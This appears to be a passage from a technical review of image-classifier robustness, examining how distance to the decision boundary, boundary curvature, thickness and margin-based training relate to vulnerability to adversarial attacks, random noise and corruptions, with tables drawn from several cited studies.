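The boundary's shape around images affects whether distance correctly ranks them by how often noise flips their labels. Researchers can't draw a surface in thousands of dimensions, but they can measure the distance from each image to the boundary in chosen directions. If the boundary near every image were part of the same flat surface, these distances would follow the same pattern for every image and differ only in scale.

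### Distances within frequency bands

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary separately at different frequencies in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). They divided the wave patterns from Nayak and colleagues' test of flipping frequency into bands, from broad areas of light to fine detail. For each band, they searched for the shortest change that switched the label using only that band's patterns. They used a version of DeepFool, so the distances are estimates and may be too long. They allowed pixel values outside the valid range because they wanted to locate the boundary, not make believable pictures.

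In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, high-frequency changes had to be much larger than low-frequency ones to reach the decision boundary. The same was true of a small network trained on handwritten digits. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary varied less across frequency bands. When random directions replaced the wave patterns, the differences between bands disappeared.

To check whether the contrast came from the design of the networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. For the digits and ImageNet, the distances largely swapped too, so the contrast must come at least partly from the images.

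The researchers then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these filtered images had a boundary much farther away at high frequencies, and it still labelled 89.7% of the original test images correctly. A network trained on the original images labelled only 27.5% of the filtered ones correctly, so it had been relying on the missing detail. They conclude that networks place the boundary close to images in directions that help distinguish the classes and far away in other directions.

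They also tested this on artificial data with 100 features. The two classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 contained only noise. The network labelled every test point correctly, and the table shows how far the points were from its boundary.

| Directions allowed | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| The other 99 directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
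| Three random directions | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |
| Three random directions among the 99 | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |

The medians support the conclusion about informative directions, and the percentiles show that the boundary wasn't flat. With a single flat boundary, limiting the change to a fixed set of directions would multiply every point's distance by the same number, so the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th would be the same in every row. That ratio is 1.9 in the first row and 6.5 in the second. The pattern of distances must therefore differ between points, unless DeepFool made large errors far from the data.

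### Noise of different colours

Coloured noise, unlike white noise, is stronger at some frequencies than at others. Uneven lighting, for example, mostly affects low frequencies. Two images at the same distance from the boundary can be equally vulnerable to white noise but differ greatly in their vulnerability to coloured noise.

Suppose images A and B are both at distance 1 from locally flat stretches of boundary. The shortest route from A to the boundary has a low-frequency part of length 0.98 and a high-frequency part of length 0.2. For B, the lengths are 0.6 and 0.8. The distance to the boundary within a band is 1 divided by the length of that band's part. Noise confined to a band flips the label with probability Φ(−distance/s), where the distance is the one within that band. With s = 0.5, the results are as follows.

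| | Distance, low frequencies only | Distance, high frequencies only | Flips, white noise | Flips, low-frequency noise | Flips, high-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1.02 | 5.00 | 2.3% | 2.1% | practically 0% |
| Image B | 1.67 | 1.25 | 2.3% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

Low-frequency noise flips A about 50 times as often as B, while high-frequency noise flips only B. This follows from the earlier covariance formula when the direction to the boundary varies between images.

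Real images may differ from each other less than A and B do. A review by the same group, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), reports that the directions from different images to their nearest boundary points are strongly correlated and lie in a small part of the input space. If most images resemble A, coloured noise will change their flip probabilities but seldom change their ranking. The plots of the frequency bands show how distances are spread across images within each band, but not how each image's distance changes from band to band, so they can't show how often two equidistant images differ as much as A and B.

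Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary at all frequencies, and most at high ones. This surprised them because the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency. The shortest distance could therefore greatly understate how much adversarial training helps against high-frequency noise.

### Large random noise near a close boundary

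Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked whether random noise can reveal that a boundary is close. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d, and the noise is drawn uniformly from all changes of length r or less. They prove that the flip probability is at most

½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For a small colour image and noise up to five times as long as the distance, this is about 3 in 10²⁸, so no flip would turn up in any feasible number of draws.

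The result depends on the distance to the boundary staying fixed as the number of features grows. Sutton and colleagues also analyse two classes that touch along a flat boundary. As features are added to this model, typical points get closer to the boundary, and the distance that noise moves them towards it shrinks at the same rate, so the flip probability stays roughly constant. Both results agree with the flat formula, in which only the ratio of distance to noise per feature matters.

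They then tested trained networks. For three of the datasets, they trained a separate small network on each pair of classes. To estimate each image's distance to the boundary, they moved the image in the direction that raised the loss fastest, tested 256 evenly spaced lengths, and recorded the shortest one that switched the label. Next they tried 2,000 random changes to each image, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of that image's distance, and checked whether any switched the label.

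This design suits a test of distance because scaling the noise to each image puts all the images at the same distance from the boundary relative to the noise. If the distances were exact and the boundaries flat, every image in a dataset would have the same flip probability. The last column below gives the share of images that should then flip at least once, calculated from the formula for a flat boundary. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.

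| Test images | Numbers per image | Flipped at least once, noise up to 5 times distance | Flipped at least once, noise up to 10 times distance | Flat prediction, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | not tested | 2.5% | practically 0% |
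| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | not tested | 1.4% | practically 0% |

The figures support the claim that a network can withstand large random noise even when its decision boundary is close to the input. Noise up to five times as long as a successful attack left most images' labels unchanged in all 2,000 draws. But the formula for a flat boundary fits the counts poorly.

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, far more images flipped than would be expected if the boundary were flat. This may be partly because the measured distances were too large, since the attack searched in only one direction and could easily have missed a closer boundary point. If the true distances on CIFAR-10 were a little over 60% of the measured ones, a flat boundary would cause about 41% of images to flip, as observed. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that following the gradient gave a much smaller average error in distance,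 but they tested a different network.

If the boundaries were flat and at the measured distances, noise should have flipped 99% of the clothing images, but 43% never flipped. Overestimated distances can't explain this, because noise would flip even more images if the boundaries were closer. The boundary around many of these images must therefore be harder for noise to reach than a flat one. The images that never flipped behaved as if a flat boundary were at least about 1.2 times as far away as measured. With noise up to five times the measured distance, 13% of the clothing images flipped, compared with about 0.002% predicted for flat boundaries. Those images behaved as if the boundary were at most about 0.6 times as far away as measured.

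Images at the same relative distance therefore differed in how well they tolerated noise, and measurement error can explain only part of the difference. The range of 0.6 to 1.2 is close to the 0.7 to 1.3 in Ford and colleagues' three examples. The first range comes from far more images, but counting the images that flipped at least once measures flip probability only crudely.

### What surrounds natural and adversarial images

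If the boundary is flat, measuring an image's distance to it in many random directions gives no information beyond the shortest distance. When sorted by length, these distances form a curve with the same shape for every image, apart from random variation in the directions sampled.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images in 1,000 random directions each until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label. For handwritten digits they used 1,568 directions. Even the shortest of 1,000 such distances is longer than the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. If the boundary were flat, it would typically be about 17 times as long for an image with 3,072 features.

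Adversarial images from an ordinary attack were easy to recognise because they lay very close to the boundary with their original label in most directions. A little noise therefore usually restored that label. Taking the most common label among 100 noisy copies of each image corrected 95% of the adversarial digits. Next, He and colleagues built an attack called OptMargin, which requires 19 shifted copies of the adversarial image to be mislabelled too. The same defence corrected only 1% of the digits altered by this attack.

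OptMargin images were still generally less robust to random noise than natural ones, but the two groups overlapped. For digits, no cutoff on either the shortest or the median distance separated them well. The researchers therefore trained a small network on the whole sorted list of distances and on how often the most common neighbouring labels occurred. For the normally trained digit classifier, this network missed 7.2% of OptMargin images and wrongly flagged 9.6% of natural ones.

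So the surroundings of an image contain information that a single distance leaves out. Some of that information may have come from the neighbouring labels rather than the boundary's shape, since the detector used both. The detector was also poor at recognising an attack it wasn't trained on, missing 74% of the OptMargin digits after training on the ordinary attack.

Adversarial training didn't always help against random noise. In random directions, it moved the boundary farther from natural CIFAR-10 images but closer to natural digits.

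### Leaving the data manifold

Most combinations of pixel values look like television static. The images that could plausibly occur in a dataset fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved sheet called the data manifold. Slightly changing an object's pose or a pen stroke moves an image along the sheet, while changing each pixel independently almost always moves it off the sheet.

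Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by generating their own images. A program turned a list of numbers into a curve, drew it on a 60-by-60-pixel grid and computed whether the curve crossed itself. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these drawings classified 98.75% of new ones correctly.

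They then attacked the network in two ways. The first changed the pixels by an L2 length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, and lowered accuracy to 12.9%. The second changed the numbers from which the program draws the image. This keeps the image on the manifold, and the program can recalculate the correct answer. Of the nine sizes of this attack they tried, the most damaging lowered accuracy only to 94.8%.

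Training on noisy drawings had a similar effect. The noise vectors were about 32 times as long as the pixel attack, so the attacked images were no longer unusual compared with the training images. The network's accuracy under the same attack was 92.8%.

The drawings also have a true boundary, where the correct answer changes. About 6% of ordinary drawings were within the smallest tested distance of this boundary, compared with 53% of the drawings the network got wrong without an attack. The ordinary network's mistakes under the pixel attack were not concentrated near the true boundary in this way. A drawing with an obvious crossing, far from the true boundary, could still be very close to the network's boundary.

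The network's boundary can be close to an image in directions off the manifold but far away along it. Each drawing depends on only 100 points, or 200 coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional pixel space. Small white noise added to a drawing therefore has, on average, at least 94% of its squared length in directions off the manifold, whereas a slight change to the pen stroke keeps the drawing on it. The shortest distance to the boundary in pixel space may therefore predict the effect of a noisy sensor reasonably well, but it can be a poor guide to the effect of changes in the scene.

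Kindermans and Staats doubt that noise training would work as well on natural images. When they doubled the width and height of the drawings and the length of the attack, keeping the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.5%. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, used an approximate manifold for small natural images. Distances measured within this manifold were generally better than other margin measures at predicting how well a network labels new images, but this is different from predicting how noise affects each image.

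### Flat in most directions and bent in a few

Some evidence suggests that the boundary is flat and some that it bends strongly, partly because the evidence comes from different slices of the same surface. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* shows several slices of one network's boundary near a single image. The boundary looks nearly straight in some slices and sharply curved in others, depending on the two directions that span the slice. If both directions are random, the boundary may be too far away to appear. This supports the earlier caution about Fawzi and colleagues' nearly straight slices.

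The review also reports that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the loss around an image curved strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most. This would explain why random noise, which spreads over all directions, often behaves as if the boundary were flat. However, curvature in the loss is only indirect evidence of the boundary's shape. For example, cubing the seed machine's score gap makes the gap curve but leaves the boundary straight.

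Adversarial training makes the loss flatter, according to the review. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reports a similar change in the boundary. The experiments on frequency bands and random directions used older networks, such as ResNet-50 and VGG19, so the distances they measured may not hold for current networks.

Strong curvature in a few directions can affect the flip probability even if the boundary is flat in every other direction. Suppose the noise per feature is a fifth of an image's distance from the boundary, and the boundary bends around the image in ten directions with a radius of curvature twice that distance. Breitung's correction multiplies the flip probability by about 1.41 for each direction, or 32 in total. Moving a flat boundary about 14% closer would have the same effect, which is enough to make the farther of two images at nearly equal distances more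 likely to flip.

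## Comparisons of whole models: does a larger margin explain greater robustness?

Researchers also use distance to explain why one network is more robust than another. They expect a network to withstand attacks better if its boundary lies farther from typical images, and several training methods are designed to increase this distance. The link is partly true by definition, because a network's robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images that it labels correctly and that lie farther than ε from the boundary. But papers usually reduce the distances to an average or a minimum, and the network with the larger value can still be less robust at a given ε.

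### Average and minimum margin

Wu and Yu distinguish the minimum margin, the distance of the image closest to the boundary, from the average margin, the mean distance over all images. In the minimum margin, a mislabelled image's distance counts as negative. Suppose three networks label the same 100 images correctly, with the distances below. The last column assumes flat boundaries and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature.

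| Network | Distances | Average | Minimum | Within 0.5 | Within 1.5 | Average flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 2.3% |
| B | 50 at 0.2, 50 at 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| C | 1 at 0.01, 99 at 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 100% | 2.6% |

The average margins are equal, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change half of B's labels and none of A's. With a budget of 1.5, B is the most robust of the three models. The minimum margin is no better a guide to robustness. C has by far the smallest minimum, because of a single image, but is almost as robust as A.

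A model's average distance to the boundary limits its robustness. If the average is m, the share of images farther than ε from the boundary can't exceed m/ε. With an average of 1, for example, at most two-thirds of the images can withstand every change of length 1.5. Readers can use this limit to check whether a paper's distances and attack results are compatible.

### How the boundary moves during training

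Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance to the decision boundary during training. After each pass through the training data, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 random images and averaged the lengths of the perturbations, in both L2 and L-infinity. Their main example is a small convolutional network trained on Fashion MNIST for 40 passes.

Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved, quickly at first and then more slowly. The decline doesn't look like overfitting, because training and test images were about equally far from the boundary throughout, and the test error was still falling during much of the decline.

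When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with images altered by PGD, the average distance to the decision boundary remained fairly high, declining slightly. For a network trained on handwritten digits, adversarial training nearly doubled the average L2 distance, and the L-infinity distance rose steadily. Both kinds of training used the same network designs, so a lack of capacity can't explain why ordinary training brings the boundary so close.

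They suggest that the loss function is partly responsible. It penalises mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them, leaving them correctly classified but still close to it. Consistent with this, misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both kinds of training.

The distances are upper bounds. When DeepFool failed, Mickisch and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the image and tried again, which could have made some of the measured distances even longer. They claim the same pattern for CIFAR-10 but leave those results to a later version of the paper. More importantly, they tracked distance and ordinary error but not accuracy under attack or noise, so their conclusion that trained networks are susceptible to "general corruption noise" depends on the assumption that distance governs the effect of noise.

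Wu and Yu found a similar decline in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, for which they could calculate every distance exactly. A theorem by Soudry and colleagues implies that, for such data, training gradually finds the straight boundary with the largest minimum margin. The minimum did rise, but the average fell, and both trends continued after the classifier had stopped making mistakes on the training data. The boundary was moving away from the few hardest digits and towards most of the others. DeepFool's errors therefore can't fully explain the decline that Mickisch and colleagues observed.

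A toy example by Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, suggests another reason why the boundary comes close to the data. They arranged two classes on the squares of a chessboard, with gaps of 0.6 between squares, and added noise features to bring the total to 100 dimensions. The boundary a network learned ran through the wide gaps. They then shifted each square up or down by 0.05 along a third axis. The learned boundary now ran through the narrow space on that axis, although the wide gaps were still there. This was an easier way to separate the classes, but it left the boundary much closer to the data.

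### When fairness moves the boundary

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* describes a case where average distance to the decision boundary and robustness fall together. The paper studies classifiers required to have the same error rate in every group. Its theory uses one feature and a threshold that separates two equally common classes, one compact and one spread out.

In one example, the compact class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other class is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 5. The threshold that makes the fewest errors is 0.79, and the average distance to it is 2.91. Giving both classes the same error rate requires a threshold of −0.67, which lowers the average distance to 2.53. The paper proves that, under certain limits on the difference in spread, the equal-error threshold has the smallest average distance of any threshold between the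 two centres.

In this example, a change of 0.1 can switch a correct label for 0.8% of inputs with the first threshold and 2.3% with the second. Vulnerability to an attacker nearly triples, although the average distance falls by only 13%, because the threshold has moved into the densest part of the compact class and more inputs lie close to it. The fall in average distance correctly indicates that vulnerability increases, but gives little idea of how much.

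For neural networks, the paper reports experiments on face photographs, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network, ResNet-50 and VGG-13. Training included a penalty on differences between the groups' losses. As the penalty increased, the groups' error rates became more equal, but ordinary errors rose and the measured distance to the decision boundary fell sharply. Boundary errors under a gradient attack were up to 9% larger than without the penalty.

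But these experiments measured "distance" as the difference between the network's two highest label probabilities. The work on margin consistency found that score gaps can rank images well within one network. They are less reliable for comparing two networks, because the gap also depends on the scale of each network's scores. A fairness penalty might make a network less confident as well as move its boundary, and the measurements can't separate the two effects. They support a link between lower confidence and lower robustness more directly than one between distance and robustness.

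### A network with a closer boundary and better results

In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) used DeepFool to measure average distance to the decision boundary and a separate attack, PGD, to measure accuracy, both on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 accuracies below are for attacks of size 0.5 in L2 and 0.025 in L-infinity.

| Network and training | Average L2 distance | Average L-infinity distance | Accuracy, L2 attack | Accuracy, L-infinity attack |
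|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.18 | 0.023 | 27% | 7% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (L2) | 0.66 | 0.082 | 64% | 61% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (L-infinity) | 0.10 | 0.014 | 55% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (L2) | 1.37 | 0.162 | 75% | 54% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (L-infinity) | 1.18 | 0.303 | 66% | 68% |

The ResNet-18 trained with L-infinity perturbations contradicts the usual account that a larger margin makes a network more robust. Its decision boundary seemed closer to the images than the ordinary network's in both norms, yet it labelled eight times as many images correctly under the L-infinity attack. Garaev and colleagues note that its average distance to the boundary was even smaller than the perturbations used in its training, and they question whether the testing method is reliable.

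The limit m/ε gives some reason to agree. Garaev and colleagues mention 8/255, or 0.031, as the radius in a standard package for adversarial training. If their L-infinity attack used that radius, an average distance of 0.014 would mean that at most 44% of images could withstand it. An accuracy of 57% would then be impossible, unless the two measurements used different pixel scales. PGD could, for example, have missed harmful perturbations, which would make the measured accuracy too high. DeepFool is a less likely source of the discrepancy, because it can only overestimate distances.

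The two ResNet-50s fit the usual account well. The one with L2 training had the larger L2 distance and did better against the L2 attack, while the other had the larger L-infinity distance and did better against the L-infinity attack. Average distance ranked these two networks correctly, but only when it was measured in the same norm as the attack.

### Boundary thickness

Yang and colleagues argue that a different quantity explains robustness better than distance. They draw a line from an image to an adversarial version of it and track g, the probability of the image's original label minus the probability of the adversarial version's label. The boundary thickness is the average length of the part of this line on which g lies between two chosen values:

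Θ = average of ‖x_r − x_s‖ × (share of the line where α < g < β)

Here x_r is a random training image and x_s is its adversarial version, which an L2 attack has moved towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They usually set α to 0 and β to 0.75. Thickness then measures the distance over which the network's preference falls from fairly strong to none. If the network stays almost certain until just before the boundary, the boundary is thin, however far it is from the image.

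The first comparison used ordinary networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, trained in three ways: without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), with it, and with mixup. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. This encourages the probabilities to change gradually between classes. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, was also highest with mixup and lowest without weight decay.

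Yang and colleagues compared boundary thickness with margins in adversarially trained ResNet-18s. They varied one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, weight decay or length of training, and kept only settings that gave over 90% accuracy on the unperturbed training images. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images. Ranking the networks by average margin did not match their order of robustness, and the minimum margin was almost zero for all of them because a few images always lay next to the boundary.

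#### Does the margin approximation weaken the comparison?

They could not calculate exact distances, so they approximated the average margin by measuring the distance to the boundary along the same lines, which is equivalent to measuring thickness with β set to 1. A bad choice of direction affects both measures, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The results changed abruptly as β went from 0.9 to 1, so the difference came from including or excluding the stretch where the network was nearly certain.

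But the approximation is too crude to show that true distance fails to explain robustness. The attack aims at a random wrong class, and with ten classes it picks the nearest one only about one time in nine. The lines come from L2 attacks, while the networks were trained against L-infinity perturbations, and the ResNet-50s above show that the two norms can rank networks differently. The definition also uses training images. An overfitted network's boundary can be far from training images but close to test images, and these networks differed mainly in how much they overfitted. The measured margin could therefore be large in exactly the networks that did badly on test images.

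If we knew each test image's exact L-infinity distance to the decision boundary, the share of images farther away than the attack's radius would rank the networks by robustness perfectly, because that share is their robust accuracy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using a convenient estimate of the average margin to predict robustness than against using distance itself.

Thickness also depends on the scale of the scores, a weakness that distance lacks. In the seed machine, the probabilities of A and B differ by 0.75 when the score gap is 1.95. The weights have length 5, so the boundary is 1.95/5 = 0.39 mm thick. Multiplying both scores by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 mm without moving the boundary.

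So thickness can't cause robustness on its own. Weight decay could produce the correlation because smaller weights make the scores change more gently, which thickens the boundary, and also reduce overfitting. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network whose probabilities swing back and forth several times along a line can have the same thickness as one whose probabilities change steadily, but be less robust. They measure along adversarial directions partly to avoid this problem.

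### Training for a larger margin

If distance to the boundary explains robustness, training can try to increase that distance directly. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) looks for the shortest perturbation that changes each image's label and reduces the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation radius for every image, whereas this method adapts the radius to each image's current distance from the boundary. Fair Robust Learning similarly trains weak classes against larger perturbations.

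Wu and Yu instead add a reward for the average margin to the usual loss. They cap the reward at a set distance, so increasing the margin of an image that is already farther away adds nothing to it. Without the cap, raising the margin of one of network B's safe images from 1.8 to 1.9 would count as much as raising that of a fragile one from 0.2 to 0.3.

They can't calculate the distance for deep networks, so they reward a larger margin in the last layer's features and penalize earlier layers for stretching distances. The results below are for simple fully connected networks under L2 PGD attacks. The smaller and larger attacks had lengths of 1 and 2 for handwritten digits, and 0.2 and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

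| Data and training | Average margin | No attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.80 | 98.2% | 49.2% | 5.1% |
| Digits, stretching penalty only | 1.36 | 96.0% | 80.6% | 34.1% |
| Digits, penalty and margin reward | 1.41 | 96.0% | 81.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.17 | 54.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, stretching penalty only | 0.45 | 50.1% | 41.7% | 32.6% |
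| CIFAR-10, penalty and margin reward | 0.54 | 50.4% | 42.8% | 35.7% |

Average margin and accuracy under attack rose together in every row, as the distance account predicts. Most of the improvement came from the stretching penalty, and the explicit reward for the margin added 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points.

With ordinary training, a convolutional network for digits had an average margin of 1.01 and labelled 87.5% of images correctly under an attack of length 2. With the stretching penalty alone, the margin rose to 1.34 but the accuracy fell to 27.0%. The figures for ordinary training are inconsistent, so this comparison isn't clear evidence against average distance as a predictor. If 87.5% of the images withstood every change of length 2, the average distance across all images would have to be at least 1.75.

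Wu and Yu estimate distances from a lower bound, so the margin of 1.01 could be far too small. Alternatively, PGD could have missed many harmful perturbations, which seems likely because doubling the attack's length from 1 to 2 lowered the accuracy by only three points. The full method's result on this network, 97.3% accuracy with an average margin of 1.40, has the same problem.

On CIFAR-10, another convolutional network trained with the margin reward did about as well as one trained adversarially. Its accuracy was 57.9% versus 61.8% under an attack of length 0.2, and 50.0% versus 47.0% under an attack of length 0.4. Training with the margin reward took little longer than ordinary training.

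#### Giving near images more weight

Distance-weighted training uses the usual perturbations but gives more weight to images near the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* multiplies each image's loss by a weight that never increases with distance, and scales the weights to average one over the dataset. Images that the network already mislabels also get large weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the method largely disregards images far from the boundary. Training starts with equal weights because distances are not very informative until the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

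This could help a network like B, in which half the images are close to the boundary and the rest are farther away than they need to be. But it relies on the PGD step counts that Wang and colleagues criticised, and its gain against PGD didn't carry over to the Carlini-Wagner attack. An image that is farther from the boundary than an attack can move it is safe from every attack of that size, so at least some of the gain must have come from something other than distance. The result is therefore weak evidence about what weighting by true distance would achieve.

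### From attacks to random noise and corruptions

Adversarial training probably changes the boundary's shape as well as moving it, so the gain in distance is unlikely to carry over in full to random noise. The ResNet-50 with L2 training had an average distance of 1.37, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary network. If the boundary were flat, noise would switch the label of an image at distance 1.37 in 1% of draws only when its standard deviation reached 0.59 per colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that much noise would hide most of the picture, and it's hard to believe that any network would keep 99% of its labels.

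Ford and colleagues' experiments with actual noise also suggest that the gain in distance only partly carries over to noise tolerance. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* reported in 2026 that adversarial training also changes the boundary's curvature. A rise in average distance is therefore not enough to predict how much noise a model will tolerate.

Transfer between kinds of attack is easier to find. Mickisch and colleagues trained against L-infinity perturbations and also got larger L2 distances, and both ResNet-50s had some protection against the norm they hadn't trained on.

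Yang and colleagues tested "noisy mixup" against both attacks and corruptions. This method sometimes replaces one of the two images in a blend with random noise, which has its own label, "NONE". A third version, the control, includes the noise images and the extra label but never blends noise with photographs. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The tests used 15 types of corruption and an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

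| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 2.0% |
| Mixup with separate noise images | 95.3% | 82.1% | 4.4% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 11.7% |

Noisy mixup thickened the boundary and improved both kinds of robustness. But training on noise and photographs without blending them gave 3.6 of the 5.1 points gained on corrupted images, so those 3.6 points probably came from training on noise or from the extra label. On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup gained only 1.2 points on corrupted images, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.3% to 72.2%.

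The mixup network labelled 78.5% of corrupted images correctly but only 2.0% of attacked ones. Nearly every image therefore had a boundary within the attacker's reach, yet most corruptions didn't cross it. The corruptions include blur, weather effects and digital artefacts as well as noise, so an average over all 15 types doesn't measure how well a network tolerates random noise alone.
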